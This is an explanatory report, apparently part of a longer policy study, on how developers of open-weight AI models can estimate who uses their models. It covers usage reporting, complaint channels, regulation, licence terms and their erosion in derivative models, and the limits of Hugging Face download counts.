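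Refusals would also distort the result. Hospitals and banks are probably more likely than hobbyists to switch reporting off, so the 10% would describe only the users who left it on. Reporting that people choose to turn on, with public code and randomised answers, seems defensible to careful critics on both sides. However, it would more often give a developer a lower bound and some examples than a reliable share. Reporting that is on by default would collect more, but would probably drive away some of the users the developer knows least about.

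### Giving people somewhere to complain

A contact point requires few resources and can reveal uses and failures that the developer never thought to test. Xu and colleagues found this with Apertus 1.0. Users mostly complained that the model's output deteriorated in long conversations, particularly when they switched languages. None of the team's benchmarks had measured this. The team then added an automatic check for repetitive output to its tests for version 1.5. Apertus also has a separate channel for data-protection requests.

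Many developers have an unplanned, informal contact point because Hugging Face gives models a public discussion page. The threads for GLM-5.3 include "Behavioral problems", "Security issue: ZCode" (ZCode is Z.ai's programming tool) and "Isn't this AI model being used as a tool of war?" The last is one user's question and is not evidence of military use, but it suggests that people will raise such matters if they have a place to. A public thread is a poor place for a nurse to describe a mistake involving a patient, so a developer also needs a private address.

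Developers should make clear what the reporting address is for. A participant in the NIST workshops said it was still unclear where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a traditional security vulnerability. With a single address for both, people would not have to decide which kind of problem they had found.

Complaints can show that a use exists, but not how common it is. Ten complaints from clinics could mean that ten clinics use the model or that ten thousand do. People who use a renamed re-upload will probably write to whoever published it, if they write to anyone, and a client whose accountant uses the model may not know it. Putting the address for complaints in the licence file and the model's documentation gives it some chance of being copied along with the model, although anyone can remove it.

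### What rules and official guidance ask for

In the European Union, a developer's duties depend on whether its model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The California report notes that open models without systemic risk are exempt from the Act's transparency obligations. Tse and colleagues list four requirements for open models with systemic risk: evaluating the model, testing it against attacks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity.

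Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits them to monitoring a model after release. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels and watching public forums and software repositories. An open-weight developer can do all of these because none requires access to logs.

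The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer that hosts its model may learn this from its own records, but the developer of an open-weight model may never learn it, in which case the deadline never starts. The duty to report therefore does little to improve a developer's knowledge of how its model is used unless the developer has also arranged ways to hear about incidents. Because these duties concern severe risks, a developer could meet them without knowing how many hospitals use its model.

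People who modify a model can take on duties of their own. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Someone who only re-uploads the weights presumably does not become a provider.

NIST's March 2026 report, AI 800-4, imposes no duties. To catalogue what makes monitoring difficult, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They describe an immature system for sharing information between companies and a lack of agreed standards, which fits the experience of open-weight developers well. But they cover only the performance and effects of AI systems themselves, not adoption or how models spread. A developer can learn from the report why nobody tells it how many organisations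 use its model, but not how to count them.

The framework by Tse and colleagues is written for open-weight models in particular. For low-risk models it recommends full release, with monitoring through whatever feedback channels are available. For models with tolerable but higher risk it recommends staged or gated release. It then proposes three indirect signals for developers that can't observe use directly:

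| Signal | What it can suggest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of comparable hosted models | Kinds of misuse that people probably also attempt with downloaded copies | People who fear detection have a reason to avoid hosted models |
| Publicly hosted derivatives | What people have adapted the model to do | Private derivatives don't appear, and publication doesn't prove use |
| Shared warnings and incident reports | Harms that another company has noticed | Someone has to notice the harm and connect it to the model |

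Tse and colleagues say these signals can reveal types of misuse but don't close the visibility gap. Z.ai is well placed to use the first signal, because it runs GLM-5.3 on its own API and can look at abuse of the same model there. But it can't tell from this how often misuse happens elsewhere. The framework also mentions watermarks and fingerprints, hidden marks that may help trace a model or its output, but says they are harder to sustain in open-weight models.

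Tse and colleagues add that developers themselves acknowledge that the monitoring of open-weight models is underdeveloped, citing Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026). Meta's acknowledgment is more general, however. In the section on future research, Meta promises further work on "more advanced methods for performing post-deployment monitoring of models", without singling out open ones. It also says that it needs to observe models in their deployed context to keep the framework up to date.

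When Meta announced the framework, it said that the same standards apply to open, API and closed releases. But its testing of open-weight models also checks what a model can do after fine-tuning. Meta commits to monitoring for cyber misuse "across our products" after release. That would cover Meta AI but not copies of Llama that other people run on their own servers.

### Who should report

The EU rules require the developer to report, while the California report would rely on hubs and hosts for periodic adoption figures.

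The Californian approach has several advantages. Hubs and hosts already have the records, and one host can report on hundreds of models in the same way, which would make the figures comparable. The approach would also work for models whose developers have lost interest or gone out of business. A host that serves many competing models has less reason to choose flattering numbers than a developer whose reputation comes from wide adoption.

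Hosts have reasons to disclose little, however. Traffic figures show which parts of their business are growing, and customers may object to disclosure. The California report suggests that companies could give commercially sensitive information to the government when they can't easily make it public. It also mentions an alternative, market surveillance by public agencies, which the UK's competition authority has begun to explore. Either approach would be more useful to regulators than to researchers or journalists.

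Tse and colleagues also look to distribution platforms, but they ask for much more than published totals. They describe identity checks on customers and usage monitoring by platforms and deployers as the main remaining controls after release. A host can count requests without reading them, but it can hardly look for misuse without examining what people write, so the privacy objection is much stronger against this proposal than against California's. Z.ai, which helped to write the framework, would benefit if others took over monitoring its models.

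Re-uploads are a problem for platforms too. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that the original model's restrictions don't reliably carry over when people upload derivatives. If the restrictions are lost, the base model's name may be lost too, and a hub would then count the downloads under the wrong model or under none.

It would probably work best for each party to report what it has records of. Hubs would publish download counts, hosts would publish request and customer numbers, and the developer would combine these with its own figures. The developer is best placed to combine them because it knows which versions it released and which hosts it has agreements with, and can explain what the total leaves out. It can start before release by asking the largest hosts for a monthly figure, since a host that declines then is unlikely to volunteer one later.

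## Reading what a licence says about expected use

A developer that gets no figures from hosts or hubs still knows the terms on which it released the model. A licence permits people to use the weights under certain conditions. Those conditions are not a reliable description of the users, though Heron's developer treated them as one when it expected mostly researchers and hobbyists.

Most popular models have few or no licence conditions that could indicate expected use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. About 61% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow nearly any use, and 15% had no explicit licence. The remaining models, about a quarter, had terms that might suggest who the users are.

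### Four kinds of term

A non-commercial limit, like Heron's, requires a separate agreement for business use. Two current examples are Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which covers a family of image models, and the licence that MiniMax (2026), a Chinese developer, wrote for its language model M2.7.

An acceptable use policy lists purposes that are forbidden to every user. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibits, among other things, the unlicensed practice of medicine or law and the operation of critical infrastructure. It also prohibits military work, but Llama has been used in military projects anyway. The policy does not grant companies based in the European Union the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. This restriction does not apply to people who use a product that contains such a model. The accountant's firm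 in Lisbon therefore has no right to run one on its office computer, but she may use tax software built on one. Even if every company obeyed the policy, Europeans would still use Llama 4 through such products.

Chae and colleagues found a policy of this kind for 21% of the 500 models. They left out Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up another 19%, because neither the licences nor the model cards (the descriptions on the download pages) mention Alibaba's usage policy. Someone who downloads Qwen may never learn that the policy exists.

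Chae and colleagues also doubt that many of these policies are binding. US courts have been sceptical of terms that users could reach only through a link and never accepted. Apache 2.0 also grants broad rights that conflict with a separate list of forbidden uses. For Apertus 1.5, which combines Apache 2.0 with a use policy, the gate makes the policy more likely to be binding but doesn't resolve the conflict with the licence.

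Some licences set a size threshold and give users below it easier terms. Llama 4's licence requires a company to ask Meta for permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model, which affects only a handful of companies. Stability AI (2024) set a much lower threshold in its Community License, a million dollars of annual revenue. Lightricks (2026), which makes the video model LTX-2, counts the combined revenue of all companies under common control, so a small studio owned by a large group may face the terms for large companies. Businesses below a threshold often have little reason to contact the developer, so the developer may know least about its smallest commercial users.

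Some licences require certain users to credit the model in public. Stability AI requires companies that offer a product based on its models to display "Powered by Stability AI" on a related website, user interface or similar place. MiniMax requires commercial users to display "Built with MiniMax M2.7", and Moonshot places a similar requirement on the largest commercial users of Kimi K2.5.

### What counts as non-commercial

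The FLUX licence permits more than research and hobby use. A company may test and evaluate a model, or use it for non-commercial research, as long as it keeps the model out of the systems it uses for real work. A charity may use the model for charitable purposes. None of these users may earn money from using the model, let it affect end users or use it to train another model for commercial purposes. An architecture firm could therefore test FLUX on old drawings, but it would need a commercial licence to use the model on a client's building.

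The licence is less clear about whether people may sell the images. One clause lets them use output for any purpose, including commercial ones, "except as expressly prohibited herein". Another forbids commercial use of the model or of "any data produced by the FLUX Model", which seems to include images. Black Forest Labs takes the more generous reading in its model card for *FLUX.2 [dev]*, which states that people can use the generated output commercially. An earlier licence, the *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License*, allowed only uses that brought in no payment from "the model or its output", but version 2.1 no longer mentions output in that passage.

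Even if the licence lets people sell the images, it might not let them run the model to make images for sale, because personal use must have no connection with commercial activity or a job. In *Commercial?*, a discussion on the FLUX.1 page, a user called MichaelBarryUK asked which interpretation was right. The user thought that offering the model as a service was commercial use, but that making pictures and then using them commercially was fine. Black Forest Labs replied with a link to the licence and closed the discussion.

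MiniMax defines commercial use as any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Selling a product that relies on M2.7 clearly qualifies. A firm that uses M2.7 only to search its own files sells nothing, but it probably hopes to save money, which is arguably a commercial advantage.

On MiniMax's Hugging Face page, a user asked whether they needed permission to write a commercial application with M2.7's help. A MiniMax employee answered that personal use is free and that companies should get in touch, since whether they pay depends on how they use the model. MiniMax has since added a list of free uses to the licence, including "development of applications" for personal purposes, but a freelancer who writes a paid app at home still can't be sure whether they need permission.

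| Use | FLUX licence v2.1 | MiniMax M2.7 licence |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist makes things for fun | Permitted | Permitted |
| A company tests the model | Permitted outside production | Unclear, since the list of free uses doesn't mention it |
| A company uses it internally every day | Needs a commercial licence | Probably needs authorisation |
| A charity uses it in its ordinary work | Permitted, unless it affects end users | Clearly permitted only for non-commercial research or education |
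| Someone sells the output | Probably permitted, but the clauses conflict | Unclear, since no clause deals with output |

Other licences define non-commercial use differently. One Stability AI licence lists "evaluation and testing" among its non-commercial purposes and does not limit this to individuals. The word "non-commercial" in a licence's title is therefore a poor guide to who may use a model. Even if everyone obeyed the FLUX licence, the model's users would include companies testing it and probably some people who sell pictures.

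### Do the users match the licence?

A developer can reasonably infer from a licence who will use a model if it also checks who gets access, as Meta did with the first LLaMA. The licence was non-commercial, and Meta gave access to applicants from universities, government, civil society and industrial research labs, so it had good grounds to expect them to use the model for research. After the weights leaked in March 2023, anyone could get them without applying or accepting the licence. The terms hadn't changed, but Meta could no longer tell who the users were.

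The visible users of LLaMA looked like researchers. Stanford researchers fine-tuned it that March to make a model called Alpaca, and they forbade commercial use of Alpaca, partly because of LLaMA's licence. A company using a leaked copy would hardly have announced it, so public projects would have been mostly research whether or not companies were using the model too.

Stability AI had a similar expectation for Stable Video Diffusion, which turns a still image into a short video. It released the model under the *Stable Video Diffusion Non-Commercial Community License Agreement*, dated November 21, 2023. Like every other developer in the 2024 Index, the company earned no points for market sectors, geography or affected individuals.

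Relying on the licence would not have helped the developer much. The licence suggests that the model will be used in research and hobbies, but the scorers rejected IBM's similar argument about sectors, which was based on its model's design. A non-commercial limit doesn't show where the model will be used, because it applies equally in Brazil and Japan. It also doesn't show who will be affected, because a hobbyist can make a humiliating fake video of a neighbour without earning any money.

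Stability AI later changed the terms by attaching its Community License of July 5, 2024 to Stable Video Diffusion's page. The new licence allows limited commercial use free of charge. Stability AI's *Stable Video Diffusion 1.1 License Agreement* (2024) applies the same terms to version 1.1, which is available through a form that asks for contact details. A small advertising studio that had been breaking the old licence could become a permitted user without changing what it did. Any description of the users based on the old licence would have become outdated at the same time.

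MiniMax M2.7 is a current example. The MiniMax employee explained that the company had tightened its commercial terms because other firms were serving poor copies of its earlier models under its name. MiniMax therefore already knew that businesses used its models, and the new licence was an attempt to control that use. The licence probably puts some people off. One person in the discussion was considering another model because they feared that making even a cent would break the licence.

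But M2.7 is also available under terms other than the non-commercial licence. NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026), a page in the chip maker's catalogue, describes the model as "ready for commercial/non-commercial use" and applies NVIDIA's terms to it. NVIDIA may well have an agreement with MiniMax that allows this. A business that finds the model there might never read the non-commercial licence, so it would be wrong to assume that no such businesses use the model. Before inferring anything from a licence, one should check which terms apply on each channel.

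### Silence from commercial users

A non-commercial licence deters some businesses from using a model and makes others less willing to admit that they use it. Suppose that 1,000 people and organisations would like to use Heron, 600 of them for research or hobbies and 400 for business. The licence deters 200 of the businesses, another 50 buy a commercial licence, and 150 use the model without one. Heron then has 800 users, a quarter of them businesses. The licence has halved business use, but the developer can identify only the 50 businesses that paid, and might conclude that 94% of Heron's users are researchers and hobbyists.

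The 150 unlicensed businesses have good reason to stay quiet, so they are unlikely to answer a survey, credit Heron on their websites or report that it gave a customer bad advice. If a download form asks about intended use, they will probably write "research". The developer's other sources of information would then seem to confirm what it had assumed from the licence, even though the licence had distorted them. The developer can reduce this problem in a survey by letting people answer anonymously, or by asking what tasks they use the model for instead of whether the use is commercial.

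The licence does give the developer grounds to act if it hears of a breach. Under the FLUX licence, a breach ends the user's rights automatically. Meta's policy for Llama 4 gives an email address for reporting unlicensed uses, and these reports can reveal users Meta didn't know about. Each report still needs checking, and competitors or angry former employees may send more of them than neutral observers do.

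It is uncertain how much of a licence a developer could enforce in court. According to Chae and colleagues, courts have not settled whether copyright covers model weights, and it may well not, because copyright requires human authorship. A company whose lawyers expect the licence to fail in court may be less deterred by it, but would still have little reason to publicise how it uses the model.

### Paid licences and public credits

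Businesses that pay for an exemption create records. Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* (2025) offered companies a licence to run a FLUX model on their own machines for $999 a month. This covered up to 100,000 images, and each further image cost one cent. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) require customers to report usage data, such as the number of images, or to run software that reports it.

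Black Forest Labs' *Technical Implementation & Usage* (2025) explains how the reporting works. The customer adds a few lines of code to its own system. After the system generates images, the code sends Black Forest Labs the number of images and a key that identifies the customer. Each model has a separate reporting address. Black Forest Labs therefore learns which customer used which model and how many images it generated, even though the model runs on someone else's computer.

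These are better data than most open-weight developers have, but they cover only part of what a usage report should. The message doesn't include what the images showed, what they were for or who saw them. The developer might work out a customer's sector from its name and its country from the bill. The count also depends on the customer's honesty. A customer that makes 250,000 images in a month owes $2,499, and it could save $1,500 by reporting only the first 100,000. Black Forest Labs would have no server logs of its own to check the reported number against.

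The standard licence does not let a business offer FLUX to others through an API, but Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms* (2025) describe a separate arrangement. Invoke, an image-generation platform, has a licence from Black Forest Labs and gives its own commercial subscribers access to the model. Unless its agreement with Invoke requires reports on those subscribers, Black Forest Labs may count hundreds of businesses as a single customer.

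Licence terms that require companies to name the model also reveal some users to outsiders. Anyone can search for "Built with MiniMax M2.7" and list the companies that display it. Most of these companies will have asked MiniMax for authorisation, since displaying the credit without it would give public evidence of unauthorised use. The list would omit companies that put the credit in documentation only their customers can read. A credit also doesn't show how heavily a company uses the model, and it can stay on a website long after the company has switched to another one.

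Heron's developer could still use such records to write, as an observed claim, "Fifty businesses hold commercial licences, and they reported nine million requests in May." It would then add that it does not know how many businesses use Heron without a licence. Together, these statements are more informative than an expectation that most users are researchers and hobbyists.

### How quickly restrictions disappear from altered copies

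Many people get a model as an altered copy that someone else has published, and they are unlikely to follow a licence they have never seen. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often restrictions remain visible as people alter and republish models. In October 2025 they collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face. From the labels, descriptions and names, they worked out 1,033,781 links between a model and one it was made from, whether by fine-tuning, compression, merging (combining the weights of several models) or similar changes. They checked a sample of 417 repositories against GPT-5's reading of the same pages. About 94% of their links agreed with that reading, and they had found about 94% of the links that GPT-5 identified.

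Xu and colleagues then looked for ethical-use restrictions, which are bans on harmful or sensitive uses such as surveillance, malware or military work. A program flagged licences in which words of prohibition appeared close to words for such uses. In a test on 200 licences, 96% of those it flagged contained restrictions, and it found 91% of the licences that had them. The audit therefore covers acceptable use policies and similar terms, but not non-commercial limits as such.

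The 1,916 original models with restrictions had 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away. A fine-tune of the original is one step away, and a compressed copy of that fine-tune is two. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell along a curve with a half-life of 1.31 steps. If the curve starts at 100%, the share after *h* steps is 2^(−*h*/1.31), or about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

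Xu and colleagues also measured how often the public evidence was good enough to tell whether a restriction applied at all, and they called such models auditable. A model fails this test if:

- it has no usable licence information
- one of its ancestors has none
- it merges restricted and unrestricted models without making clear which terms apply

Only 38% of models were auditable after one step. More than half were auditable at some depths between two and four steps, perhaps because people prefer to build on well-documented models. The share then fell to 26% after six steps and 9% after seven.

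The "governance horizon" in the title is the first depth at which no more than 20% of models are auditable, which was seven steps. It is also seven steps with a cut-off of 10%, six with 30%, and only one with 40%. The horizon makes the problem sound more distant than it is, since the evidence is already missing or unclear for most models after one step, and most descendants are within a few steps of the original.

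Merging seems to weaken restrictions slightly further. When people merged restricted models with unrestricted ones, 6.6% of the resulting models carried a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the scored parent models were restricted. Differences in the age of the models could explain some of this gap.

To find out whether restrictions fade like this in open projects generally, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. They started with packages under the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute modified versions to do so on the same terms. They scored the licences of packages that depend on these from 0 for permissive to 1 for strict. The average fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step of dependency and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference from models to the fact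 that software packages declare their dependencies in a standard form that programs can read. A model's restrictions carry over only if each new publisher chooses to restate them.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is imprecise. The fall at the first step was about as steep for software as for models, so the two differ only in the later steps. One curve also measures the average strictness of licences, while the other measures the presence of use restrictions. And a package that depends on another is not an altered copy of it.

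Xu and colleagues simulated possible remedies for missing licences. Copying licences from earlier models in the chain hardly moved the horizon until more than half of the gaps were filled, because many chains contain no licence to copy. Requiring every publisher to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, moved the average horizon to 8.5 steps when half of the gaps were filled and to almost 20 when three quarters were.

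The audit covers one hub at one point in time and leaves out repositories with restricted access. Its definitions may also overstate the problem, because a licence counts as unknown if it is neither on a list of permissive licences nor flagged for use restrictions. A fine-tune with a clear non-commercial licence but no list of forbidden uses would apparently count as a model with missing evidence.

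If a copy of a model shows no licence restrictions, that does not prove that anyone has breached the original licence. The publisher may have left the licence field blank by oversight, and the people who use the copy may be doing nothing that the original licence forbids. Xu and colleagues point out that the original terms may still apply in law even when nobody can see them. Some licences require publishers to pass the terms on. The FLUX licence, for instance, requires a copy of the licence and a notice, so someone who leaves these out may be breaking that clause, but the omission would not show that anyone had used the model commercially.

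The findings weaken any expectation based on the original licence. If non-commercial limits disappear at a similar rate, which nobody has measured here, only about one in five copies of Heron would still show the limit after three steps. A business that downloaded a copy without the limit could break the licence in good faith, and would have no reason to hide its commercial use.

### When the licence permits almost everything

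In 2026, some large developers moved to permissive licences for new models. These licences lack even the weak clues about expected use that restrictive ones provide. Meta released Muse Glimmer, which can run on a laptop, under the Apache 2.0 licence on August 10, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, called this a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old". Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, previously a hosted model.

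In 2025, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, introduced OpenMDW, a permissive licence that covers all parts of a model release, including weights, code and documentation. NVIDIA announced in May 2026 that it would use OpenMDW for future releases in four families of models. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), published on the licence's own website, reports 48 releases from 12 publishers by the end of August, excluding copies and compressed versions made by others. NVIDIA accounted for 30 of them, so adoption elsewhere was still modest.

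The count also showed that the hub's label for one model from BAAI, a Chinese research institute, had at times named a different licence from the one in the model's files. Anyone who wants to know the terms should open the licence file and note the date, because developers may change their terms after release.

Not every developer is moving in this direction; MiniMax tightened its terms for M2.7. Permissive licences were already the norm among the most popular models in January 2026, when Chae and colleagues did their count. The change matters most for developers such as Meta, whose older licences at least ruled out some uses and required the largest companies to ask permission.

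Apache 2.0 allows a hospital, a casino or an army to use Muse Glimmer, so the licence gives no reason to rule out any of them as users. Hugging Face describes the model as intended for coding, document analysis and personal assistants, but that doesn't show how people actually use it. Meta also loses information that restrictions could provide, because nobody has to buy a licence or display the model's name in a product, and people have far fewer breaches to report.

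Businesses can describe their use of Muse Glimmer in case studies, job advertisements and survey answers without admitting to a breach of the licence. A survey of its users would therefore probably get more honest answers about business use than a survey of the first LLaMA's users would have. Meta would still have to find the users first, because the licence doesn't require them to contact the company.

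## Counting downloads

Even when a licence places no requirements on users, the developer usually has one figure to report, the number of downloads shown on a hub. Hugging Face, for example, showed 410,074 downloads in a month for GLM-5.3. Hugging Face counts requests for particular files, so this figure is neither the number of people who got the model nor the number of copies they made.

### What Hugging Face counts

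Hugging Face stores each model in a folder called a repository. A large model's weights may fill dozens of files. The repository usually also contains a small text file, config.json, which describes the model's design so that software can load it. If Hugging Face counted requests for every file, one person fetching one large model could add dozens of downloads.

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the company counts only requests for certain files, which it calls query files, to avoid counting one download several times. The usual query file is config.json, although the makers of a software library can set a different rule for models that work with it. Fetching a whole repository with 40 weight files therefore counts as one download.

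Both GET requests, which retrieve a file, and HEAD requests, which retrieve only details about it, such as its size, count as downloads. Software that already has a copy of a model can send a HEAD request to check that the copy is current, which adds a download even though the request transfers no weights. A script that reads config.json without fetching the weights also adds one.

People can also download the weights without adding to the download count. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* gives two likely causes of a zero count. The repository may contain no query file, or people may be using a program that fetches only the weights.

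Hugging Face counts downloads differently for some formats. GGUF is a popular format for compressed models that people run on their own computers, and one repository often offers the same model at several levels of compression. Hugging Face counts every GGUF file, so copying a repository with eight of them adds eight downloads, though the company says that most people download only one file. For image models that work with its Diffusers library, it counts either an index file or a weight file at the top level of the repository, because some people load the model through the library and others download the weights manually.

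Hugging Face's model download counts include repeat downloads by the same person. Its *Publisher Analytics* describes the daily figures available to paying organisations as "not deduplicated by user". The company is stricter with datasets, counting all the files that one IP address fetches within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*.

The download count on a model's Hugging Face page covers the past 30 days. Hugging Face also keeps an all-time total, which can fall. In June 2026, users in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* reported falling totals for several models. One reply sensibly advised treating a fall as a revision of the counter, though outsiders could not tell whether Hugging Face intended the fall. Anyone who quotes an all-time total should give the date they read it.

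Organisations on the Enterprise Plus plan can buy better data, in the form of a log of individual requests. The log gives the time, the country, the type of request, the software that sent it and a scrambled code for the user's account or IP address. With it, Heron's developer could leave out HEAD requests and count distinct codes. The count would still be inexact, because everyone in a hospital may share one IP address and a single test system on rented machines may use hundreds.

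### An invented month of downloads

The following example is invented. Suppose that Heron's developer has one repository with the original weights, which follows the config.json rule, and another with eight GGUF versions. Only six things happen in a 30-day month:

| Event | Downloads that Heron's developer sees | People served |
|---|---|---|
| A software company's test system fetches Heron 500 times a day | 15,000 | 0 |
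| A hospital fetches Heron once and uses it in the care of its patients | 1 | 50,000 |
| A hobbyist copies the whole GGUF repository | 8 | 1 |
| A bank's script fetches only the original weights | 0 | 2,000 |
| A manufacturer gets Heron from ModelScope | 0 | 300 |
| A student fetches a compressed copy that a stranger published | 0 | 1 |

The developer sees 15,009 downloads, all but nine of them from one company's test system. If the developer announced "15,000 downloads", the number would be accurate, but it would reflect that company's software tests almost entirely.

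Programmers often run automatic tests whenever someone changes their code. If each test starts on a fresh machine with no stored files, it has to download the model again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automatic tests download OPT-125M, a small, old model that hardly anyone otherwise uses.

One remedy is to count at most one download per user per day. The test system would then add 30 downloads instead of 15,000, if Hugging Face recognised its machines as one user. But the hospital would add only one, so the test system, which serves nobody, would still appear 30 times as important.

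The hospital's single download is also realistic. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that a large deployment can count as one download if the organisation stores the model on its own machines and never returns to the public copy. Cloud companies can likewise serve many customers from one stored copy. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from ModelScope, cloud providers' catalogues and Ollama's library. This omission could be large, since Ollama has nearly 9 million developers, according to TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads*.

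Adding up the figures from every channel would not solve the problem, because a student who tries the original model, two compressed copies and a version from Ollama would be counted four times.

### The study of 2.2 billion downloads

Longpre and colleagues had better data than outsiders normally get. Several of them worked at Hugging Face, and they used its internal records to compile weekly downloads for public models from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, reasoning that few people other than the developer used them. The remaining 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models accounted for 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of all downloads.

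They also took the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Many models appeared in more than one week, so the sample contained 2,875 models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Paid annotators read these models' documentation and recorded details that Hugging Face's own data often lacks, such as how the developer trained the model and whether it was based on another model.

Old models still distorted the figures, because outdated software keeps downloading them automatically. For many of their results, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation, reasoning that a better or more efficient version usually exists by then. This is sensible for measuring popularity, but it would miss a hospital that spent a year testing a model before using it.

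The study found that companies' models fell from 69% of downloads in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while models from individuals with no stated affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, those from Chinese organisations took 17.1% of downloads and those from American organisations 15.8%. The national percentages are based on where publishers have their headquarters, not where downloaders live.

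Some of the accounts with the most downloads repackage other people's models. lmstudio-community, which converts models for use on personal computers, received 16.4% of downloads of recent models, while DeepSeek's own account received 9.6%. lmstudio-community and two similar groups together accounted for more than a fifth. A developer that counts only downloads from its own account can therefore miss much of the interest in its model.

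Models that generate text, the kind used in chatbots, accounted for only 20% of downloads in 2025. Image generators accounted for 23%, as did models that sort text into categories or turn it into numbers for a search engine. Most downloaded models were small. The median had 406 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), but the mean was 20.8 billion because a minority of downloads were of very large models.

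About 7% of downloads went to models made by altering a base model at least twice. The publisher of such a model started from an already altered version that the original developer may never have seen. The 7% figure is rough. Longpre and colleagues also give shares for three methods used in the second round of changes, and these add up to 16%, which is compatible with 7% only if many models went through several of the methods. The 7% figure also comes from the sample of 2,875 popular models, so it may well be too low for the hub as a whole, where models altered more than once are mostly obscure.

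### Current totals and developers' claims

Lambert and Brand count downloads for about 1,500 well-known language models. They obtained monthly figures for the largest developers from Hugging Face and have recorded the public totals every day since July 2025. They removed suspicious spikes from the older data but did not limit the count to one download per user per day.

Lambert and Brand count 2.04 billion downloads up to the start of March 2026. Chinese models account for 1.15 billion, American models for 723 million and European models for 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942.1 million and Meta's Llama 476.0 million. Qwen overtook Llama only in September 2025, when each had about 325 million. Lambert and Brand also give a total of over 3 billion for the same models and period, presumably without filtering.

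Hugging Face's summer report later counted 2,045 million Qwen downloads in 2026 alone, according to TNW. If that covers January to July, it averages about 290 million a month, nearly twice the 153.6 million that Lambert and Brand counted in February. Qwen may have grown that fast, but Lambert and Brand also leave out models that don't generate text, such as those for search. Hugging Face's figure is even less comparable with the 2.2 billion downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted for the entire hub over five years, because they excluded repeat downloads on the same day and Hugging Face apparently did not.

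The totals that developers announce are higher again:

| Family | Announced total | Counts based on Hugging Face data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3 billion by August 2026 | 942.1 million by March 2026 (Lambert and Brand); 2,045 million in 2026 alone (Hugging Face, as reported by TNW) |
| Llama | 1.2 billion by late April 2025 | 476.0 million by March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) |
| Gemma | 1 billion by August 2026 | No total in either source |

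The Llama figure comes from a 2025 news story, *Google's Gemma AI models surpass 150M downloads*, and is two and a half times what Lambert and Brand counted almost a year later. The two numbers could both be right, because Meta may have included downloads from other hubs or of altered versions published by other people, and Lambert and Brand's filter may have removed real downloads along with the suspicious ones. But the gap is large enough that an announced total and an independent count should not appear in the same chart.

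Even two figures from the same hub can be hard to reconcile. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's summer report, says that 85.6% of 2.96 million public models had fewer than 200 downloads, which leaves about 426,000 with 200 or more. Longpre and colleagues had found twice as many such models a year earlier, using a stricter counting rule. Hugging Face must have changed either the models it included or its method, and the news account doesn't explain which.

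### Comparisons that downloads support

Longpre and colleagues recommend using downloads to judge broad trends and relative popularity, not as precise measurements. A trend is most reliable when the downloads come from one hub and are counted the same way throughout. If Heron's monthly downloads rose from 20,000 to 60,000 and no single source in the request log accounted for the increase, interest in Heron probably grew.

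Downloads can also show which of two models attracts more interest if the models are close in size, age and format. Size matters most. According to 华尔街见闻, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Small models run on ordinary computers and are convenient for software tests, while one copy of a very large model on a server can serve thousands of people. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral and three other developers combined, but this doesn't show that the six were used as much.

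Lambert and Brand try to correct for this with their Relative Adoption Metric, which compares a model's downloads with a target for its size class. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short. These results are good evidence of unusual interest in the first two models, but they don't mean that either had 17 times as many users as a typical model of its size, because the metric is still based on downloads.

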